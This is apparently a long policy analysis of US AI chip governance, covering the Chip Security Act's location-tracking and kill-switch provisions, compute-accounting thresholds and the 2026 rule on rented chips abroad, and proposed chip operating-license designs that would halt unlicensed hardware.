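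The June 2026 text omits workload verification, modified functionality and the open-ended objective. It still requires Commerce to examine any other method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's complaint about mechanisms that slow or disable a chip therefore fits the 2025 bill much better than the 2026 text.

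The June 2026 text expands one power while narrowing the others. Both versions let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip. The 2025 version let it demand the necessary information only from companies with an export license or similar authorization. The 2026 version extends that to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips, which might include a landlord who provides security for a data center in Johor.

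Although the bill does not order a real-time feed of location data to agencies, Commerce could build a register of every exported AI chip and its user, and verify the entries in whatever manner it thought appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with how supporters describe the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the location data would stay with companies unless they had a diversion or tampering to report, and that agencies would get no real-time feed.

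Rehman, who supports the bill, wants the anti-smuggling register to be compulsory, partly because the records "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". The treaty Rehman has in mind would pause AI development. Critics fear this connection between anti-smuggling records and enforcing a halt.

Violating the Chip Security Act would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which carries fines, prison terms and the loss of export privileges. Companies would also have limited means of challenging Commerce, because the June text applies section 1762 of the 2018 law. That section exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual route to judicial review. A company could still raise constitutional objections. Sastry and colleagues wanted judicial review as a safeguard for any scheme of this kind.

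### Into the defense bill

Congress might have taken years to vote on the bill as a standalone measure. Including it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets US defense policy, is safer because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century.

Cost was not much of an obstacle to the Chip Security Act. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the burden on private companies would fall below the legal threshold for a major mandate (CBO, 2026). It said the likely mechanisms were on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. On July 15, Senator Banks's office posted a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the Senate's package of agreed changes to its defense bill would include the Act and two related measures. A week later, the House passed its own defense bill by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was stalled,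 MeriTalk reported.

Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and he gave it on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signaled support. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills, and Bloomberg expected the final text within days. Any of the June wording, including the clause on off-switches, could change until that text appears.

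The package is aimed at foreign access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and nobody in these accounts proposed slowing AI development in the United States. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese firms that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Warren, who supports all three bills, described the Chip Security Act as a rule that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

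### Does the bill forbid off-switches?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the provision it quotes as proof only prevents the text from being construed as requiring them. The bill's wording does not prohibit kill switches.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision dated July 15, 2025, includes a provision on kill switches that the original bill lacked. In the June 2026 text, the provision says that "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require, among other things, any mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Congress is therefore not ordering the Secretary of Commerce to require off-switches, but the clause doesn't prohibit the Secretary from requiring them.

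Another item in the same list preserves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers under export control law. Commerce already decides whether companies may export advanced chips to many countries, and it can attach conditions to its approvals. This clause would not prevent a future Secretary from making a lock on the chip one of those conditions.

Supporters could make the better argument that the bill's basic requirement gives Commerce little basis for demanding an off-switch. An agency needs legal authority for what it demands, and that requirement is about showing whether somebody has diverted a chip, which an off-switch does not do.

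The protection against kill switches is weaker at the later stage. After its study, Commerce may require "enhanced" mechanisms, and the study covers methods for preventing unauthorized use, which a kill switch would do. Commerce's lawyers could argue that this gives the department enough authority to require one. Nvidia's lawyers could answer that an enhanced tracking tool is still a tracking tool, and that Congress would hardly say it was not requiring kill switches if it meant to let Commerce require them. Nvidia's reading seems more natural, but a ban would avoid the dispute.

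If a chip-tracking law also bans mandatory locks, Congress would have to vote to lift the ban before locks could be required. Without a ban, a Secretary could try to require them through a regulation or a license condition, and Congress would have to vote to stop it. Passing a law is hard, so the side that doesn't need one has the advantage. The absence of a ban therefore adds modestly to latent enforcement capacity, and a dozen-word sentence in the law could remove most of that addition.

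None of this gives Commerce a working off-switch. As the Action Fund correctly says, software that times a chip's replies can't disable the chip, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would keep running. The June text also includes a clause stating that it doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Like the earlier clause, though, this one doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them.

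### Foster's plan

Foster has wanted to stop unlicensed chips from working from the beginning. In early May 2025, ten days before Huizenga introduced the bill, he told Reuters that he was planning legislation that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls.

The bill that followed required the tracking but left ways of changing a chip's functions to the study. By June 2026, the study no longer covered them either. In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to the summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), advanced GPUs would need operating licenses, and a check would have to confirm the license before a chip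 could connect.

This looks more like a plan carried out in stages, with the easier stage first, than function creep on Foster's part. He described both halves of the plan in public before either was in a bill, and 18 months later he still wanted the half he had not got. Legislators often work this way, and there is nothing underhand about it when they are open about their plans.

Congress as a whole has moved away from Foster's second stage. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the sponsors removed the parts of the study closest to it, added the clause on off-switches and changed a "shall" to a "may". Huizenga, the lead sponsor, put his name to those changes. A member who votes for tracking in December 2026 has not agreed to operating licenses and can vote against them in 2027. Foster's remarks are good evidence that one influential sponsor has a motive to go further, but little evidence about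 whether a majority does.

The first stage would help the second more with administration than with engineering. Commerce would know from the register who holds exported chips, and so who would need a license. It would also have staff, rules and several years of practice. But location software runs on a chip that is already working, whereas a license check must be able to keep the chip from working at all. Chips sold under the Chip Security Act might not have such a lock, so Foster's scheme would probably have to wait for new firmware or a new generation of hardware.

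The scope of Foster's licenses will matter more than their origin. His 2025 plan concerned licenses under export controls, which would not cover chips in American data centers. The account of his 2026 plan describes licenses to operate advanced GPUs, without that restriction. If American chips needed them too, whoever issued the licenses could stop domestic training runs, a power that the Chip Security Act does not address.

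### Backdoors and the Clipper chip

Nvidia argued against off-switches in an August 2025 statement by its chief security officer, David Reber. His main argument was that a switch built into a chip is a vulnerability, no matter who is meant to control it. He said an attacker who learned how to trigger it could shut down many machines at once, including GPUs in hospital scanners and other equipment unrelated to AI training. Reber also warned that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology, and he objected that the government would be ordering companies to add a weakness to their products when they have a duty to find and fix weaknesses.

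This argument is strong against hardwired off-switches but weaker against the Chip Security Act, which does not require them. The Action Fund says it doesn't want backdoors or kill switches either, and it cites Nvidia's own statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." It argues that location software is such a feature, and that the software's function would be disclosed and it would use the secure channels through which Nvidia's chips already prove their configuration.

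That reply addresses the concern about security but only partly addresses the one about control, because customers can no longer decline a location check once the law requires it. Nvidia's own rule for foreign neoclouds has since weakened its position on this point.

In its statement, Nvidia compares built-in controls with the Clipper chip, as do critics of the Chip Security Act. The US government announced Clipper in 1993 as a chip for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government would keep a copy, split between two agencies. The chip sent a short block of data with every call. An investigator with legal authorization could use that block to identify the chip, collect both parts of its key and decrypt the conversation.

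Security experts objected that the algorithm was secret and that stored keys would attract thieves, putting honest users' calls at some risk. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a capable caller could forge the identifying block and so get strong encryption that investigators could not read. The government abandoned the scheme a few years later.

The Action Fund lists three differences between Clipper and location checks. Clipper needed new hardware, while a software update can add location checks. Clipper gave access to what people said, while a location check reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. Clipper also relied on a classified algorithm, while companies would run the location checks openly and Commerce would report to Congress in unclassified form.

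The second difference is the most important. An attacker who broke into a location system would learn where the chips were, which is useful to a burglar or a foreign intelligence service but gives no access to a model or its data. Foster's operating licenses are closer to Clipper, because someone other than the owner would hold keys that affect every device, and anyone who stole or misused those keys could do widespread damage.

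Blaze's discovery also matters for location checks, since a well-funded smuggler might fake the reply. But a faulty location check would at worst miss some smuggling. It wouldn't expose anyone's secrets, and the Commerce Department could still send an inspector.

The market is also different now, because buyers have far fewer alternatives to tracked AI chips as long as Nvidia's are in short supply. Most buyers who disliked Clipper used other encryption. A tracking rule could therefore remain in force despite the kind of unpopularity that contributed to Clipper's failure.

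### Can it be done?

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, objecting that its tracking mandates were new, untested and possibly infeasible. Trade groups also argued that many data centers are air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) and that nobody had validated the technology at a global scale. The Action Fund calls the demand for validation a Catch-22, arguing that the groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it as a reason not to proceed.

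Foster's account of what Nvidia told him contradicts the association, whose case has grown weaker even without that account. In December 2025, according to Newsroom America, Nvidia would not elaborate on whether its new monitoring tool could prevent smuggling. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the company's written testimony for the Senate hearing a year later, describes Fleet Intelligence as a technology Nvidia has "developed and deployed" to help detect and prevent smuggling. The testimony adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

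The bill's wording answers much of the objection. Commerce could require only techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law, and air-gapped sites could use audits or attestations. An association that thinks signal timing is infeasible would therefore probably see more inspections instead. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but only after meeting other conditions and giving Congress 30 days' notice with detailed figures.

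The remaining doubt is about reliability. Software that works well on 100,000 chips belonging to cooperative customers can still fail against people who make a living by evading it. This is a reason to expect less of the bill, both as a remedy for smuggling and as a first step towards a halt, since an authority trying to stop AI development would face more determined opponents than smugglers.

### Beijing's response

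China responded to the possibility of tracked chips before any American law required them. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, 11 weeks after the House bill was introduced and before any committee had passed it. The regulator supported its accusation by citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied the accusation and published its statement against off-switches within a week. Later in August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

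The marked-up draft with the clause on off-switches was two weeks old by then, but the official bill was still the May version, which called for a study of ways to modify a chip's functions. A suspicious official in Beijing could have read that version and concluded, much as Foster did, that location checks were the first part of something larger.

China had other reasons to discourage purchases. It wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it was in a trade dispute with the United States. The regulator may have believed the accusation or just found it convenient, and the summons alone doesn't show which. Either way, a proposal in Congress had given China grounds for a public accusation that Nvidia had to answer. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes a further protest in July 2026, when the three bills were on their way into the defense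 bill.

Such reactions can weaken American control over AI chips, which depends on foreign buyers continuing to want American designs. If fear of an off-switch sends them to Chinese suppliers, Commerce will have authority over a smaller share of the world's chips, whatever the law allows it to require. The June text would have Commerce assess foreign competitors every year, which suggests that the bill's drafters are aware of this risk. A clear ban on off-switches might reassure some buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, but it would probably do little to reassure Beijing, which has no reason to trust that an American law won't change.

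## Compute accounting: from reporting training runs to licensing rented chips

A location check can show that a chip is in Johor, but not how much work it has done or for whom. Compute accounting, the measuring and reporting of how much compute someone owns, rents or has used, helps establish both. Governments already base legal duties on these measurements. In 2023 the United States told developers to report their largest training runs, and the European Union later imposed safety duties on the makers of models above a certain size. In November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department began requiring licenses for chips in foreign data centers that serve large Chinese customers.

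### Counting the operations in a training run

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

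The other way is the hardware calculation behind the estimate of 78 days for 50,000 H100s:

*C* = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

The same formula gives the number of chips a developer needs to meet a deadline. Suppose the developer has 100 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and its H100s achieve 40 percent of their peak speed.

1. Each chip performs 990 trillion × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
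2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip performs about 3.42 × 10²¹ operations.
3. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3.42 × 10²¹ gives about 29,000 chips.

The two formulas use different evidence, so an outsider can check one against the other. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in this kind of arithmetic. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the first formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At full speed, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the reported hours. The figures are consistent if utilization was about 33 percent, which is ordinary. If DeepSeek had reported 300,000 chip-hours, the implied utilization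 would have been over 300 percent, and an inspector would have known that something was wrong.

The estimate depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times too much. Number format also matters, because an H100 can perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but both count equally toward the FLOP total.

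### Reporting at 10²⁶ FLOP, safety duties at 10²⁵

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the first of these thresholds. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, had to tell the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and hand over the results of their safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was only 10²³ operations. Owners of computing clusters also had to report each cluster's size and location if its peak speed reached 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at the speed used above.

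The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. It did not require anyone to get permission to train a model. In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly, but it never finished that rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

The reporting duty was easy to revoke because it consisted only of a presidential order and some paperwork, and a later president could cancel the order. The revocation also came before many models had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the first publicly released model above 10²⁶ FLOP was probably xAI's Grok 3, which appeared in February 2025.

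But a later government could restore the duty as easily as it was cancelled by asking for the figures again, since developers still count their compute to plan and pay for it. California did so within the year with Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, which applies to developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. The largest of them must publish their safety plans, and developers must report serious incidents. The state's count also includes operations used to refine a model after its main training run.

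The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 accept either of the two formulas for estimating training compute and allow an error of 30 percent.

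A count suits this role because a developer can calculate it before there is a finished model to test. Because the presumption can be wrong, a developer may argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable as those above it. The Act does not require approval before training, but the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict their models since August 2026.

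### Measuring capacity instead of work

The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 uses a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the measure for its controls on individual chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is almost unchanged. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about number formats that affects FLOP counts.

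The new rule's threshold is 12 million points, added up over all the chips concerned:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so roughly 333 of those reach the same level.

FLOP thresholds apply to the total work in a training run, while TPP measures how fast a group of chips could work. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and about 13 months to perform 10²⁵, but they could match the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 in about five months. The TPP threshold is therefore far below the American reporting duty of 2023, but a customer just under it could still repeat one of the best Chinese training runs of 2024. A company that keeps renting 700 H100s would never reach the TPP threshold, even though its total computation would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 months.

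### The rule on rented chips

For years, Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced American chips could rent them abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data center could therefore serve customers in countries where exporting the chips required a license.

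The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of this gap. BIS released it in mid-November as an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19, before the public had commented. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order that replaced the older term.

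Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement applies wherever the data center is located. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as a unified whole. The requirement also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

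The rule's text attaches the license requirement to the chips, and Wiley's lawyers think BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without abandoning it. News reports have tended to simplify this. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), for example, describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. The practical difference is small. If a neocloud in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese firm, the change of use requires a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

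Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". Like Nvidia's requirement to install Fleet Intelligence, that threat relies on control over the supply of new chips.

A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore avoid the license requirement by accepting regular reporting, while its Singaporean competitor needs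 a license.

The administration did all this without a vote in Congress, and apparently without leaving the drafting to the agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The White House could act quickly through the export control system, using a unit of measurement and a licensing office that already existed.

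Licensing policy can also change direction quickly. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had relaxed the rules on direct sales of certain chips to China and Macau, replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse them with case-by-case review. The November rule also uses case-by-case review, which gives officials a great deal of discretion, so it could permit most large rentals under one administration and almost none under the next.

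The November rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the parameters of some models, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce it. This was the second time in two years that the United States withdrew a scheme based on counting compute, but the withdrawal was partial. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the provision applying American export law to foreign-made chips based on US technology. Without that provision, a license requirement for data centers anywhere in the world would be much easier to avoid.

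Early reports suggest the rule is having an effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in roughly the first two weeks, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may only be waiting for licenses. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and use rented chips abroad to run them.

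They have the hardware at home to do it. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite the restrictions. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is enough power for roughly a million of them. A licensing rule for foreign data centers would not cover these chips.

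### The records behind a license

To comply, a cloud company has to know who its customers are and who owns them. BIS demands "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. A company can't defend itself by saying it didn't ask, because export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them. Companies generally have to keep export records for five years.

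The license requirement applies to only a small group of customers, but providers have to check a much larger group to find them. A Singapore company renting 1,000 H100s may have a parent in Shenzhen, or may resell the capacity to a company that has one. The provider can't tell without asking, so it will probably end up with ownership records for every large customer, including American and European ones.

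Most of what it collects would also help an authority that wanted to limit training.

| Record | Use under the BIS rule | Use for a limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's headquarters and ultimate parent | Shows whether the customer counts towards the threshold | Identifies the developer |
| Number and model of chips | Gives the total TPP | Gives the peak speed |
| Sites and the links between them | Shows which sites to add together | Shows whether one training run could use them all |
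| Start and end of the rental | Shows when the customer was above the threshold | Gives the running time |
| Utilization | Not needed | Turns a maximum into an estimate |
| What the chips were doing | Needed for one exemption | Separates training from serving users |
| Chips rented from other companies | Needed only for linked sites | Needed to catch a run split between providers |

An ordinary invoice is enough to estimate the most computation a customer could have done. If a customer rented 2,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips could have performed at most about 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers, or twice that on 8-bit ones. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, they would have performed about 4 × 10²⁴. An official enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ could rule out this customer without looking at its code and focus on the few that had rented 20 times as much. This supports Ansari's view that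 cloud records are the most readily available way to monitor training.

The invoice is much less useful when a developer owns its data centers, as several of the largest do. The authority would then have to rely on the developer's own records, or on chip sales and power readings.

The law would need to change more than the records would. BIS could extend its licensing to all large customers of foreign data centers by issuing another rule, and it already contemplated something nearly as broad in the AI Diffusion Rule. Export controls are a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model in Texas, since nothing leaves the country. The government used the Defense Production Act to require reports in 2023, but a general ban on training would stretch that act considerably, and a new law from Congress would be a much safer legal basis for one. The November rule therefore adds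 most to American power over foreign developers and foreign clouds. For a domestic halt, it would provide customer records and administrative practice, but no authority to order one.

The authority is open to argument even abroad. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", and companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to contest them. The Remote Access Security Act, one of the bills Nanos and colleagues expect to advance, would settle much of this by writing remote access into export control law.

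### Why fixed thresholds wear out

A threshold in FLOP or TPP stays the same while the models that developers can build below it improve. Barnett's range for this progress is a 3- to 60-fold reduction each year in the compute needed to train an equally capable model. At the low end, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, and a customer renting just under 12 million TPP could train it in less than five months. At the high end, a single H100 could train it in two weeks, though it is hard to believe that progress could stay that fast for three years. Even the slow rate would make a threshold obsolete within one presidential term.

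As developers use more compute, fixed thresholds are already covering more models, which Sastry and colleagues' skeptic might worry about. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, in March 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models.

Regulators can respond by changing their compute thresholds. The European Commission has the power to adjust its threshold, and BIS can amend its own by rule. Raising a threshold reduces the burden on ordinary developers but exempts more capable models. An authority trying to prevent a particular level of ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in smaller companies, universities and eventually individuals. This is the most plausible way for compute accounting to become more intrusive, since it could happen even if regulators acted in good faith and pursued only their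 original purpose.

More computing now also happens after the main training run, when developers have models attempt many problems and reinforce the successful attempts. The simple formula is inaccurate for this stage, because an attempt that the developer discards still takes about two operations per parameter for every token, even though the model learns nothing from it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, largely because it gained more from this later stage. Ranking the two by compute alone would therefore have placed GPT-4.5 above the more capable GPT-5.

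European and Californian law count this later training, but not the compute a model uses when it answers questions. A model that writes 100 times as many tokens to work through a problem uses roughly 100 times as much compute and may give a much better answer, but its training total does not change. BIS's measure avoids this weakness because it counts 758 rented H100s the same whether they are training a model or running one. But it also treats a company serving a chatbot to the public like one building a new model.

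A chip count is least informative about what the chips are used for. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. A TPP total can't distinguish a recommender from a language model, so a data center that relies on the exemption has to either take its customer's word or examine the customer's work, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. It will have to examine the work if BIS wants better evidence than a signed statement.

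Customers can also split their work among providers. A Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s from each of five companies whose data centers have no links to one another, and each company could be below the threshold. Training one model across such sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens across three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3. Running copies of a finished model at separate sites is easy by comparison, so the rule is harder to evade for a large training run than for everyday use. To detect the split, an official would need the five companies to pool their customer records or would have to collect the records centrally.

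## Chips that stop without a renewed license

A regulator with complete records of who rents which chips still has to send someone to stop a forbidden training run. An operating license is a digital key that a chip needs to run, so the chip itself would stop if the key weren't renewed. Foster's planned bill would require such licenses, and since 2024 researchers have published designs that show what they would involve.

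### How an operating license works

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module for every high-performance data center AI chip. The module, a protected circuit, would check that the chip had genuine, up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) and, where the rules required one, a valid license. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically.

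Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a similar proposal the same month. O'Gara and colleagues summarize its three parts: a license that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, energy or time. According to Ansari, RAND's version would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that rate, 100,000 throttled H100s would together be as fast as 1,000 running normally. That is still more than the 758 that reach the threshold of the US rule on rented chips, so a regulator who wanted a real halt would need to cut performance below 1 percent.

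Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that could run as new firmware on existing chips. It works like this:

1. The owner reads the chip's identity number and sends it to the issuer with an application. The issuer can ask who the owner is, where the chip is and what it is for.
2. If the issuer approves, it writes a small file containing the chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps in which a chip works. It signs the file with a private key that nobody else holds.
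3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. It also checks that the file names this chip and that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip records the license number, so that the same file won't work twice, adds the allowance to its meter and starts working.
5. The meter counts down. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

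Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second, so this license would last about six and a half days. A 90-day license would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ cycles. The owner can carry the license file to the chip, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. For this reason, researchers often call the scheme offline licensing.

The issuer can attach other conditions to the license, such as where the chip may operate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that would deactivate or limit themselves if moved to an unauthorized area. The proposal is meant to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to provide perfect security or replace export controls.

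All these designs stop the chip by default. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. To stop a company today, a government has to find legal authority, issue an order and enforce it. If every chip needed a renewed license, the government would only have to stop issuing renewals. The chips could also stop without anyone having decided to stop them, if the licensing agency lost its budget or staff.

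The designers openly discuss uses beyond export controls. Petrie's 2024 design is meant mainly for those controls, but it would also let regulators withhold licenses more broadly if they discovered very dangerous capabilities. CNAS likewise starts with smuggling and later mentions uses in international agreements. It points out that the features, once mandated by governments, "need not be used immediately" and would allow a rapid response to new threats. In effect, CNAS is advocating a latent capacity for enforcement.

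Petrie writes that a further firmware update could add finer limits on how owners use their chips. The 2025 paper suggests licenses that work only for particular models or approved tasks, and a log of what each chip has computed. With those features, an issuer could decide which models a company may run, as well as whether its chips run at all.

### How quickly a refusal takes effect

Suppose that every chip has a 90-day license and that renewal dates are evenly spread. If the issuer stops renewing today, one-ninetieth of the licenses run out each day. After *d* days, the share of chips that have stopped is

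*d* / 90

so half the fleet stops within 45 days and all of it within 90. For a license of any other length, that length replaces the 90.

After a renewal is refused, the chips can keep working for another 45 days on average. Before their licenses run out, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the 10²⁶ FLOP at which American developers had to report a training run in 2023.

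| License length | Half the chips stopped | All stopped | Work 100,000 H100s could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

These totals slightly overstate what the owner could get from the chips. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so the run would be disrupted as soon as some of them stopped. The owner would have to regroup the chips with the most time left on their licenses and continue on a shrinking cluster.

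An owner who expected a refusal could save up licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators require an attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before they grant more. In the 2025 design, the chip generates a new random number for each request and accepts only a license made for that number, so spare licenses are of little use. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so a power cut during a halt would stop a chip immediately, even if its license had weeks left.

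### What an attestation module already supplies

Fleet Intelligence and the proposed location checks rely on a chip's ability to prove its identity and the state of its firmware. An operating license needs the same ability and several other features. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, already has many of these features, according to Petrie's reading of Nvidia's documentation and Ansari's summary of the RAND report.

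| Part | Already on the H100 | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A key fixed in the chip at manufacture | Licenses tied to that identity |
| Firmware control | The chip rejects altered or outdated firmware | Firmware containing the license check and the issuer's public key |
| Protected memory | A record of the oldest firmware version the chip may use | Room to record used licenses; nobody outside Nvidia seems to know how much is free |
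| Meter | Counters for operations, memory traffic and power | A link to the allowance, and protection against the owner |
| Stopping | The chip will not start if its firmware fails the check | A way to halt a running chip when the allowance ends |

The startup check in the last row is already close to a license requirement. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as an extreme throttling action, because a chip with unapproved firmware does nothing. Nvidia signs the firmware, so it already decides which firmware an H100 will accept, and it could write a version that requires a license.

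Attestation alone is much weaker, because a chip that fails the check keeps running. Some cloud customers use attestation to withhold a decryption key from a machine that fails, but this protects only their own data, and the owner can still use the machine for something else. An attestation module therefore has most of the parts of an off-switch, but lacks a mechanism that stops the chip when it fails the check.

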